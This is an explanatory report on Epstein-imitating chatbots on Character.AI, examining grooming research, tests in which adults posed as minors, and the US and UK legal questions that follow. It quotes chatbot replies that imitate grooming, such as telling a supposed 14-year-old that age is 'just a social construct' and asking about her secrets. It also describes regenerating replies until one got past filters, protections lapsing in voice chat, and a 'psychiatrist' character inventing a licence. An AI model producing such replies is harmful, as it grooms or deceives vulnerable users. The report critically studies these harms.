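*Grooming*, a guide from the British child-protection charity NSPCC for people who work with children, defines grooming as building a relationship with a child to gain trust and "a position of power over the child, in preparation for abuse". The wording comes from the National Crime Agency. According to the guide, an abuser wins trust with attention, gifts, sympathy or outings, then gains power by cutting the child off from family and friends. Secrets, and sometimes blackmail or shame, stop the child from telling anyone.

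Other organisations divide grooming into steps. *Online Sexual Predators*, by the Canadian digital-literacy charity MediaSmarts, lists six: making friends, developing trust, assessing the risk of discovery, creating an exclusive bond, introducing sex, and obtaining images or physical contact. Making friends usually takes longest and can account for 40% of the messages. *Get the Facts About Grooming*, by the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, starts earlier, with the choice of a victim, and ends with control through fear or false affection.

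Dismissing an age gap, though not a separate step on either list, helps to make relationships between teenagers and adults seem normal. According to MediaSmarts, abusers pursue this aim whether they move slowly or quickly. Contrary to popular belief, they rarely lie about their age. The child usually knows that the other person is much older, so the abuser has to give a reason why that doesn't matter, such as "Age is just a social construct."

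Groomers may also tell a teenager that she is unusually mature. In RAINN's *When Love Isn't Love*, Michelle Denault, whose high-school teacher groomed and abused her, explains that children who are groomed come to believe they are the ones driving the relationship. Adults can misread such relationships too. The NSPCC warns professionals that the phrase "older boyfriend" can make an exploitative relationship sound healthy.

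Even an objection to the child's age can be part of the manipulation. The NSPCC gives "I think you might be too young" as an example of reverse psychology that makes the child feel in control of what happens next. "Jeffrey Epsten" wrote something very similar to Metro's tester before welcoming the same user as an 18-year-old. The remark was a weak safeguard and fairly convincing dialogue for Epstein, so a moderator can't treat every comment about a user's youth as a sign that the character responded safely.

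Several of the published replies match behaviour that the NSPCC or MediaSmarts describes:

| Grooming behaviour | Reply from an Epstein character |
|---|---|
| Giving the child attention and compliments | "Bestie Epstein" flattered Webb and called itself her bestie |
| Offering trips or outings | "Jeffrey Epsten" invited the user to an island |
| Using secrets | "Bestie Epstein" said it was its job to know Webb's secrets |
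| Suggesting that the child may be too young | "Jeffrey Epsten" called the user "a bit young for this island" |
| Making an age gap seem normal | The character in Futurism's test called age "just a social construct" |
| Turning the child against family and friends | None published |

These replies come from separate tests, apparently of three different characters. RAINN advises adults to look for patterns of behaviour instead of single incidents, and none of the published extracts from the Epstein chats is long enough to show a pattern. Grooming is also by definition preparation for abuse, and a chatbot has no plan to meet the child or obtain pictures, so strictly speaking the characters imitated grooming.

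The imitation could still do harm. RAINN attributes the damage of grooming to long manipulation, the abuse that usually follows, and the survivor's discovery that a trusted person exploited them. A chatbot can't commit physical abuse, but it can keep up the manipulation for months, and sexual messages can distress a child even when a chatbot wrote them. A child who has heard from a friendly character that age doesn't matter may also be less alarmed when an adult says it.

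### Tests in which adults posed as children

The tests most like the Epstein ones date from late 2024. For Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots* (2024), reporters posed as a 15-year-old in one chat and a 16-year-old in another. They chose characters for their alarming public profiles. One, "Anderley", had been used in more than 1,400 conversations, and its creator had openly described it as having paedophilic tendencies.

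Anderley called the supposed 15-year-old mature for her age and wrote that the age gap "makes no difference". It urged her to keep their conversations secret and then turned to sexual subjects. The site's filter cut off some of the characters' replies, but the site then invited the user to generate another, and the reporters could repeat this until one got through. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a professor at Purdue University who studies online sex offenders, read the logs and called the replies "definitely grooming behavior". The company conceded that its moderation should have caught some of the words in the profiles.

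Because the reporters looked for predatory characters, their results are weak evidence about the rest of the site. They are better evidence about the Epstein characters, whose creators also chose to imitate an abuser. Futurism does not specify what age it declared for the account, so the replies may have come from the adult model.

#### Fifty hours on minors' accounts

The campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative avoided both problems in the larger test they published in September 2025. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each, according to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. They registered four at their stated ages and the fifth, a 12-year-old called Olivia, as 13, the youngest age the site accepted. The company should therefore have treated all five as minors and given them its stricter model.

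For each child, the researchers searched for ten characters that suited the child's interests, such as Star Wars or basketball, and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then continued with the 26 characters that made suggestions of their own and seemed curious about the user, and dropped the other 24.

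The researchers spent about 50 hours chatting and logged 669 harmful replies, an average of one every four and a half minutes. They counted each reply once, however many sentences it contained.

| Category | Harmful replies | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | 15% |
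| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The first category ranges from excessive praise and offers of gifts to simulated sexual activity, and the total counts them together. All of these replies came from characters with adult personas.

Several characters dismissed an age gap in almost the same words as the Epstein character. One imitating the singer Chappell Roan told a supposed 14-year-old that "age is just a number" and would not stop it from loving the user, as Futurism also reported. Another, a 21-year-old artist, used the phrase with Olivia. The under-18 model could evidently produce such replies too, from characters whose names would not worry a parent. The report's list of the 50 characters does not include Roan or the actor Timothée Chalamet, another of its examples. It is therefore unclear whether the best-known quotation comes from the 50 hours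 or from additional chats.

The filters blocked some of the most explicit replies, including one from the artist character. The character then proposed moving to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private. Real abusers often move a child to a more private service to avoid moderation, and the model was probably imitating that pattern. In another chat, a character posing as a therapist asked a tester's age, and the site stopped her from typing that she was 13. Blocking a child's age removes information the model needs to respond appropriately.

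An account registered to a 14-year-old might have been able to open "Bestie Epstein" in 2025. In early 2025 Character.AI had stopped teenagers' accounts from using characters based on real people. Yet the researchers, who opened their accounts after March of that year, talked to imitations of the American footballer Patrick Mahomes and the podcaster Joe Rogan. Either the restriction had gaps or the company had relaxed it.

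#### What the count leaves out

The average of one harmful reply every four and a half minutes does not describe an ordinary teenager's experience. The first conversations with all 50 characters took about 12 and a half hours, so the remaining 37 or so hours went to the 26 most responsive characters. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics to see how the characters would respond. They also decided which replies were harmful, and worked for organisations that campaign for tighter rules. Without a count of all the replies, nobody can calculate what proportion were harmful.

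Jerry Ruoti, then Character.AI's head of trust and safety, responded that "this type of testing does not mirror typical user behavior", though he accepted that the company had to keep making the service safer. His objection was fair for some of the prompts, but much of the testing consisted of ordinary remarks, such as a user saying she was 14 and lonely.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reached a similar verdict five months earlier, rating Character.AI's risk to minors "unacceptable". Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford on the assessment. Its testers used both adults' accounts and accounts modelled on teenagers, including a 14-year-old and a 17-year-old. They started from a list of harms, such as sexual misconduct and self-harm, and tried to get characters to produce each one.

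Many of the prompts from teenagers' accounts were refused. But for some testers, the protections seemed to disappear when they switched from typing to voice. In one voice conversation, a character engaged in sexual role-play with a tester who had said she was 14. This gap is worrying because a company might test its typed replies thoroughly and never find it. Like the reporters' chats, these tests don't show how often a teenager would get such replies by chance.

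ParentsTogether reports that Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant rather than a character written as a predator, also told a tester that "age is just a number". She was posing as a 14-year-old girl whom a 24-year-old had asked out online. The Epstein character's use of the phrase may therefore come more from the model than from its creator's description.

### Evidence about real children

No child took part in any of these tests. Adults posed as children, so the tests show what chatbots say to such users but don't measure harm. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advised ParentsTogether Action, wrote that the relationships in the transcripts "could set problematic norms about intimacy and boundaries". Her prediction applies what is known about child development and online exploitation by people to chatbots, and the transcripts can't confirm it.

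To measure how predatory characters affect children, researchers would have to follow real minors over time. They couldn't ethically assign minors to use such characters, so they would need to compare children who had used them with similar children who had not. The comparison would be difficult because lonely or troubled children may be more likely to spend time with chatbots, and the NSPCC lists low self-esteem and previous abuse among the things that make a child more vulnerable to grooming. If these children later did worse than their classmates, some of the difference would have existed before they used the characters.

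*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes newly unredacted parts of a suit by Kentucky's attorney general. They contain conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots are said to have encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards. State officials also say that the company's stored chats include explicit conversations with children, according to *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories* (Bell, 2026). If they are right, what the testers found also happened to real minors.

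Parents may not notice that their child is talking to chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a girl whose separated parents had agreed to monitor her phone use and read her text messages. Neither knew that she was talking to AI characters, or much about the services that offer them. Parents who search a child's messages for a suspicious adult can easily miss a conversation with a chatbot.

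A lawyer who represents families told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that she had seen emotional dependency, lost sleep, withdrawal from relationships and delusions. Her cases, which involve ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, are claims on behalf of clients, and people who had no problems with a chatbot have no reason to contact her. Such cases can show that serious harm may occur, but not how common it is.

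#### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Much of the coverage of Character.AI mentions two deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. (ParentsTogether Action dates his death to October 2024, which is when his mother sued.) He had talked at length to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after confiding in a character based on Hero from the video game *Omori*. Her parents sued in September 2025.

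The deaths and the use of the service are established, but the claim that the chatbots caused the deaths is an allegation. Setzer's mother alleged that the company sexually and emotionally abused her son through its chatbots and that this led to his death. Peralta's parents alleged that the character drew their daughter away from her family and did not direct her to help when she wrote about suicide. Common Sense Media states as fact that a chatbot encouraged Setzer to kill himself, but Harrison Dupré reports that the company settled the families' lawsuits in 2026, so no trial determined what part the chatbots played.

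Neither case involved an Epstein character, so neither is evidence that one has caused a death, although articles that mention the two cases alongside the Epstein characters can leave that impression. The cases are relevant because they suggest that a teenager can become deeply attached to a character, and that the danger may not depend on the character being a villain. A 13-year-old also seems more likely to spend months confiding in a kind young hero than in an Epstein character. If the harm to children on the site could be measured, most of it might well turn out to have come from characters that no blocklist would include.

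### What survivors object to

Gabrielle Shaw, who runs the British charity the National Association for People Abused in Childhood, said chatbots of real abusers risk "normalizing abuse, glamorizing offenders" and silencing people who already find it hard to speak, according to RadarOnline. She added that the chatbots "make a joke of serious sexual crimes" and retraumatise survivors.

Her claims need different kinds of evidence. The published replies support her claim that the characters joke about sexual crimes. The name "Bestie Epstein" is itself a joke, and "Strictly PG-13 fun!" is a punchline about taking someone to watch girls. She gave no figures for her claim that the characters retraumatise survivors, but as the head of a charity that supports survivors, she is well placed to know about their experience. Her claim about normalising abuse is a prediction about how other people's attitudes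 will change, and a report co-written by the law professor Clare McGlynn makes the same prediction. As summarised by Durham University (2026), the report found that chatbots permit role-play of child sexual abuse with few safeguards, and warned that this risks making such abuse seem legitimate.

Shaw's objection would apply even if the age limit worked perfectly. A survivor can come across a character in search results, a shared screenshot or a newspaper article condemning it. Many of the women Epstein abused as girls are still alive, and they did not agree to appear, even by implication, in other people's role-play. The characters also tend to present him as abusers like to present themselves. Denault's account of her teacher is about charm and affection, and a definition that makes Epstein a witty host leaves out what his victims later understood about him.

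#### The Epstein memes

Critics said much the same about the wave of Epstein memes that began in late 2025 and grew after the release of the files. Jokes about him were already common in 2019, when "Epstein didn't kill himself" became a catchphrase. The newer ones often used AI. People made videos of him dancing, edited themselves into pictures as his friends, and joked that anyone who complained was annoyed at not being invited to the island. Some of the memes were antisemitic. There were also games, including *Five Nights at Epstein's*, in which the player tries to survive on the island. In March 2026, schools in Wake County, North Carolina, found pupils playing it.

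The critics argued that the memes minimised the suffering of victims and turned rape into content. The 2019 catchphrase, which was about a powerful man's death in custody, did help keep the case in public view when interest might have faded. But clips of Epstein dancing contain no accusation, and a person who has seen fifty of them before reading about a single victim may find it hard to take the subject seriously.

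The chatbots grew out of the same humour as the memes, but the important difference is that a chatbot replies to one person and uses what that person has written, while a video is the same for everyone and a viewer who finds it tasteless can scroll past. If a 14-year-old opens an Epstein character because she found the videos funny, she is in a conversation with it herself.

### Why anyone would defend the characters

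One defence of such characters is that fiction needs villains, including realistic ones. Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita* is narrated by a child abuser who is charming, funny and full of excuses, yet few people would want to ban it. Wei and colleagues made much the same point in their study of character platforms. Common Sense Media also grants that role-play and shared storytelling on Character.AI can encourage creativity, though it wants all minors kept off the site.

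*Lolita* is a weaker precedent for defending these chatbots as fiction than it first appears. Nabokov controls every sentence, and he lets the reader see the girl's misery through the narrator's excuses. No author shapes a chatbot's replies in this way. The model writes whatever suits the character, and users have to notice for themselves that the character is lying. The chatbot also speaks directly to the user, while the reader of a novel watches the abuser talk to somebody else.

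Satire is a separate defence of the characters, but it covers only jokes about the powerful. Epstein was rich, escaped serious punishment for years and knew presidents and princes. Mocking such people is one of the oldest uses of comedy, and it would be odd for a platform to allow jokes about every politician except those who had known him. The defence does not cover a joke that invites the user to watch girls, because that joke does not mock anyone powerful.

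The last part of the defence is that adults may choose their own entertainment, even if it disgusts other people. That is a good general rule, and since November 2025 Character.AI's chats have in principle been for adults only. But Seigfried-Spellar feared that a potential offender could find encouragement in a predatory character, or use one to practise. "You're learning how to groom," she told Futurism. This is a serious possibility, but she did not say how often it happens, and the same fear could justify banning many crime novels.

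#### A history lesson

A teacher might put an Epstein character on the classroom screen and have a group of 17-year-olds question it about how he recruited girls and why prosecutors treated him leniently. The purpose would be serious, and Shaw's worry about glamorising Epstein would apply less, because the whole class would be trying to catch him out. The lesson might even help some pupils recognise grooming.

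An Epstein chatbot used in a history lesson may give false answers, either because it repeats legends from its training data, such as the "client list", or because it imitates a man who would have lied. Pupils can't tell which answers are true, and a teacher would have to check each one against the court records. The fiction defence doesn't help, because a history lesson is supposed to be true. A character based on an imaginary detective who had worked on the case could answer the same questions without flattering anyone, and a good documentary would be better still. There is no strong reason to forbid such lessons, but they are a poor argument for keeping Epstein characters on the site.

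#### An adult's dark satire

An adult who has proved her age might write a scene in which a reporter meets Epstein's famous guests at the jetty, and each explains that he came only for the snorkelling. Epstein hovers behind them, correcting their stories. The scene mocks the guests' evasions, no girl appears in it, and it might leave a reader angrier about the case. The defences of fiction, satire and adult choice all apply to it, and a rule that prevented her from writing it would be too strict.

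Shaw's objection still applies here to some extent, but mainly to publication. A private scene that one adult writes for herself is unlikely to upset a survivor who never learns of it. Once she publishes it under Epstein's name, it appears in searches beside the "Bestie" and the volleyball jokes, and other users can steer the conversation however they like. The platform could reasonably let her keep the scene private but refuse to list it publicly. She would lose an audience on one site but could still publish the finished text as a story elsewhere. Character.AI's ban on impersonation would already have allowed it to refuse the listing.

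#### A character that courts a user who says she is 14

In the remaining case, an Epstein character flatters a user, she says that she is 14, and the character tells her that age doesn't matter. If she really is 14, the defence fails. The character is using an abuser's methods on her, rather than showing her how they work, and the exchange does not satirise anyone powerful. Adults' freedom to choose their entertainment does not extend to her. Whatever produced the reply, its wording encourages her to discount her age, which ought to end the conversation.

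The best remaining argument for letting these scenes continue is that a user who says she is 14 may be an adult writing a story. Often she will be, since the chats are now meant for adults. But wrongly stopping the scene does far less harm than wrongly letting it continue. An adult loses an evening's role-play, whereas a child receives an imitation of grooming from a character named after a man who abused girls her age.

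The comparison can be put in numbers. Suppose that the second mistake is 100 times as bad as the first, and let *p* be the proportion of users in this situation who really are children. Stopping every such scene does less harm than allowing them all if

100 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/101, which is about 1%.

The figure of 100 is invented, and someone who cares more about fiction might choose 20, which would raise the threshold to just under 5%. Nobody has published the true proportion of children among users who say they are underage. Before the ban, about one in ten American accounts had a declared age under 18, and people who say in a chat that they are 14 are presumably more likely than the average user to be children. The ban should have reduced the proportion, though by an unknown amount. It would still have to be very low before the adult's interrupted story became the greater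 concern, and she could write the same scene in a word processor.

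## Who is legally responsible for what a user-made character says

Suppose a 14-year-old American opens a Character.AI account in March 2026 with a false date of birth and finds an Epstein character. It flatters her, and when she writes that she is 14, it replies that age doesn't matter. No court is known to have ruled on a conversation like this. Under American law, the company is the party most likely to be liable because its model generated the reply, but its main defences have had only one early test in court. Many of the newer chatbot laws would not clearly cover the reply because they focus on explicit sexual material and self-harm.

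### The user who wrote the character

The character's creator wrote its name, description and greeting, perhaps months before the chat, and never met the girl who said she was underage. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly persuade, or try to persuade, a minor to engage in unlawful sexual activity. Writing a few lines about a charming financier with a private island, for any user to talk to, probably doesn't meet that definition. The English offence of sexual communication with a child requires an adult to contact the child for sexual gratification. A language model is not a legal person, so it can't commit either crime.

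The creator would be in much more trouble if the definition told the character to court children. Nobody has published the definitions of the Epstein characters, so it is unclear whether any did. To win a civil suit against the creator, the girl's parents would have to identify the creator and prove that a few lines of description, rather than the model, led to the reply. The creator might be another teenager, although in December 2024 the company stopped minors from publishing characters.

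English law gives prosecutors slightly more options. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible No More* that the Obscene Publications Act could apply to the public descriptions of characters made for abusive role-play. They also point to the offence of sending a grossly offensive message over a public network, which doesn't require anyone to receive the message. They think prosecutions are unlikely because police are unaware of the problem and have other priorities. Their argument concerns role-play of rape, incest and child sexual abuse, so an Epstein character whose description and greeting are only suggestive would be harder to prosecute.

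Character.AI's rules place much of the responsibility on users. The company told eSafety that when it filtered one of the model's replies, a pop-up warned the user to follow the terms of service. It also banned or suspended users if its model produced new child sexual exploitation material in response to their prompts. This approach may be sensible for an adult who keeps asking for such material, but it makes little sense for a 14-year-old who mentioned her age and received a reply she hadn't asked for. A company can use its terms to decide whom to ban, but a court doesn't have to let them determine who caused the harm, and minors can often void contracts.

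### Section 230 and replies written by a model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is the reason American websites are rarely liable for what their users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory restaurant review, the restaurant can sue the user but usually not the website.

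The protection depends on who provided the content. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so one piece of text can have more than one provider. A service that helped create the text loses the protection for it.

The creator of an Epstein character typed the greeting, so Section 230 would probably protect Character.AI from a claim based on "Want to go to Love Island and watch girls?" Section 230 is less likely to cover the reply to the girl's age, because the company's model generated it.

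Character.AI could argue that its model is a neutral tool because a creator chose the character, the user chose what to type, and the model merely continued their text. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from other people's pages, and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot's reply is a more elaborate version of such an extract.

The leading case on shared authorship, a 2008 federal appeals court ruling on Roommates.com, makes this argument difficult. The site, which helped people find housemates, required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them on their answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop any unlawful discrimination that resulted, so Section 230 did not protect that part of its service, though it did protect an open box in which users could write whatever they liked. The test was whether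 the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

A character definition resembles an open text box that the user fills in, but the chatbot's reply goes well beyond it. If the definition contains three sentences about Epstein's manners and his island, and the model adds an argument that a girl's age doesn't matter, the company's software wrote the objectionable part. The company would have a stronger defense if the creator had put that argument in the sample dialogue and the model had repeated it. The definition could therefore be important evidence in a lawsuit.

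Some prominent people share this reading of the law. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's content and so falls outside the protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it was not meant to cover generative AI. None of these statements binds a court. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a judge to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, so that case produced no ruling on it.

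### The free-speech defence

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company instead argued that the chatbot's replies were speech and that holding the company liable for them would violate First Amendment rights, including its users' right to receive speech. If a court accepted this argument, the girl's claim would face some of the same obstacles as a claim against a novelist.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of Garcia's claims continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

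Her reasoning matters for the Epstein characters because constitutional protection of speech depends partly on someone having something to express. Nobody at Character.AI chose the sentence about social constructs, and the character's creator may not have intended it either.

There are also good arguments for protecting a chatbot's output as speech. People have a right to read and hear things as well as say them, and a user may value a story regardless of who or what wrote it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that games deserve the same protection as books even though players take part in the action. Game designers don't foresee every scene a player will produce. If a court treated a chatbot's words as unprotected noise, a government could also suppress political satire written with a chatbot's help.

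Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the company would not automatically win. States may keep minors from seeing sexually explicit material that adults have a right to see, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. These decisions would be of limited use in the girl's case, because the published Epstein replies are not explicit. Her lawyers would do better to argue that she is suing over how the company built its service, not over an opinion about age.

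### The chatbot as a defective product

American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a dangerous defect without proof that it intended harm. The injured person may argue that the design was unsafe or that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. Such claims normally concern products like cars and ladders, and courts have been reluctant to extend them to ideas.

A 1991 case shows the difficulty. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that they could not bring a product-liability claim against the publisher over faulty descriptions in the book, because the product was the physical book and not the information in it.

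Judge Conway made a similar distinction for Character.AI. She allowed Garcia's product claims over defects in the app, but not over ideas or expressions in the conversations. One of Garcia's complaints was that the company did not check ages properly.

The girl's conversation falls on both sides of this line:

- "Age is just a social construct" is an idea, and a suit based only on that sentence would probably fail as a product claim.
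- The service took no action when a user wrote that she was 14, which is a fact about its design. Her lawyers could point to a safer alternative, such as a rule that ends the role-play and asks for proof of age.
- The company let anyone open an adult's account by typing a false date of birth, and it could hardly call such lies unforeseeable. It had introduced software to estimate ages, so the dispute would be about whether that was enough.

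The girl would also have to prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. If she closed the app unharmed, she would probably have no claim worth bringing. If she became seriously ill after months of similar conversations, the company could blame other things in her life and point out that she had lied about her age. The reporters' chats could not support such a suit, because no reporter is known to have been harmed, but their transcripts could still be evidence that the company knew of the problem.

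### The settlement with the families

Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case in January 2026, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). Character.AI later described a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" by families over alleged injuries to minors in a statement to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*‘Social media on steroids’*, 2026).

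Because of the settlement, no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling. She had decided only whether the case could continue if Garcia's allegations were true. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The settlement spared the families years of litigation and let the company avoid a precedent that might have applied to every character on its site.

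The case also left Google's responsibility undecided. Judge Conway had allowed claims against the company to continue, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the technology. A Google spokesman told Horwitz that the company had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

### Kentucky's suit over promises of safety

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state.

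The state's main claim is under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company called child safety a "top priority" and presented the service as suitable for children, while knowing that its chatbots had harmful conversations with minors. This claim largely avoids the dispute over who wrote a chatbot's replies. A company's promises to parents are its own words, so Section 230 gives it little protection, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading claims about a product.

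The complaint has five counts. A second consumer-protection count concerns the collection of children's data. Another is based on a state data-protection law that took effect a week before Kentucky sued and treats data from children known to be under 13 as sensitive. Of the remaining two, one alleges breaches of privacy and the other alleges unjust enrichment, meaning that the company should give up money it made unfairly. The state calls the service "defective and unreasonably dangerous" but brings no product-liability claim, so it doesn't have to show that a defect injured a particular child.

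Kentucky also alleges that minors can still get around the ban on under-18s and reach open-ended chats by giving a fake birthdate, as the girl in the example does. To show the founders' attitude, it quotes Shazeer saying in a 2023 interview, "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can." The quotation shows enthusiasm for a fast launch, but it doesn't prove that the company deceived anyone.

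The state asks for an order to make the service safe, along with restitution and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. Much would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of 10,000 children, the maximum would be

10,000 × $2,000 = $20 million.

Counting each misleading statement once might bring the total to a few thousand dollars. Each breach of a later court order could cost up to $25,000.

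#### The unredacted allegations

The first public version of the complaint had many passages blacked out. On 7 October 2026 Coleman filed an unredacted version, which his office shared with Reuters. One passage describes a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive. The user quoted the chatbot as saying "you are just a kid who have mental illness" and urging them to jump off a bridge. According to the complaint, the help centre replied with an automated message promising to look into the report.

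Kentucky also quotes chats about starvation and self-injury, but Horwitz notes that their circumstances are unclear, and the state does not give every user's age. The email may be the most damaging item for the company because it suggests that the company was warned, whereas a transcript alone shows only what a chatbot wrote.

In a case like Kentucky's, a state could likewise use an Epstein chatbot's reply as evidence that the company's assurances were false. It would not have to prove that telling a 14-year-old that age doesn't matter is unlawful. Consumer protection law therefore seems the best suited of existing American laws to this conversation, though any penalty would normally go to the state, not the girl.

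### Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot psychiatrist

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company over characters that pose as doctors. The state's case began when an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. Her description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Emilie had about 45,500 interactions.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the chat. The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she answered that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a licence in Pennsylvania, and when asked about the licence, she gave an invalid number.

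The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. It alleges that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to present itself as a licensed doctor. *No AI Law, No Problem*, an analysis by the American law firm Duane Morris, points out that the law is decades old and that a user created the character. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. It wants a court order to stop the conduct, and the state's Shapiro Administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues.

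Emilie raises the same question of authorship as an Epstein character. A user apparently described her as a psychiatrist, but the model probably made up the licence number during the chat. The company could reply that a character is fiction and that a disclaimer in every chat reminds users they are not talking to a real person. That reply is stronger when a user asks for a story about a hospital than when a man describes his own symptoms and asks about medication.

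Pennsylvania's law could not apply to Epstein characters, because the roles they play, financier and friend, do not require a licence. But the state's argument that a company is responsible for what it allows a user-made character to claim would help other prosecutors if the court accepted it.

Neither court appears to have decided its case by early December 2026. The company's bankruptcy in October complicated both cases. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, but not those by governments enforcing public-safety or consumer-protection laws. The two states can therefore probably continue to seek court orders, and Kentucky can ask the court to set a penalty, although the bankruptcy court would handle its collection. Kentucky's claims against Shazeer and de Freitas are separate, since neither founder filed for bankruptcy with the company. Both states also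 joined the coalition that opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

### New state laws on chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over several conversations. Character.AI fits this definition well. An operator must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours.

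The part of the law closest to the girl's conversation requires an operator to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user it knows is a minor, or from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The line "Age is just a social construct" is neither an explicit image nor a direct instruction of that kind. An operator wouldn't break this rule even if its character spent weeks flattering a child, asking for her secrets and telling her that her age doesn't matter.

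The company might also say that it didn't know she was a minor, since her account gave an adult's age. Her lawyers would answer that she had said she was a minor in the chat. The outcome could depend on whether a company counts as knowing what is in a message that its computers processed but none of its employees read. If it doesn't, a company could escape the duty by not looking for such messages.

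Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit interactions. The bill would have put more weight on the design of the service and less on whether a single reply broke a particular rule.

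New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. An operator could therefore comply while its Epstein character continued to make romantic advances to a user who said she was underage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

Other states followed in 2026. *AI Chatbots* (Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science, 2026) counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Ten of the bills that passed had provisions specifically for minors. Most of the legislation addressed dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, so many of the new laws may have the same gap as New York's. The commission also described a White House order that discourages onerous state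 AI laws but exempts child safety, which is one reason legislators concentrated on minors.

Virginia had not passed either of the two chatbot bills introduced there. The commission recommended trying again with rules that "target design features rather than content". That approach would suit the girl's case, because a rule requiring a service to respond safely when a user gives an age under 18 would apply however the chatbot worded its reply. A ban on the phrase about social constructs would miss every paraphrase and invite a First Amendment challenge. Pennsylvania's governor has proposed requiring age verification and parental consent for companion chatbots, which might have kept the girl from opening the chat.

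### The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act would apply to Character.AI if the user lived in Britain. The Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content with one another, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't obviously fit any of these groups. But in November 2024 Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in an open letter that it covers services where users make chatbots and publish them for others, including chatbots that imitate real or fictional people. In Ofcom's view, the text these chatbots produce counts as user-generated content.

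In the United States, Section 230 means the company is not responsible for a chatbot's reply if the law treats it as a user's words. But in Britain, treating the reply that way brings the company under a regulator, because the Online Safety Act makes services responsible for managing the risks of what their users share.

A service covered by the Act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including grooming, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. If children are likely to use the service, it must also protect them from legal but harmful material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

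The Epstein character's reply is less certain to count as prohibited content. Text is illegal content under the Act only if it amounts to an offence, and the offence of sexual communication with a child depends on an adult's intention. For a bot, services must consider the intention of the person who can be assumed to control it. The character's creator wasn't present and may not have intended such a reply, and the company's staff didn't know about it.

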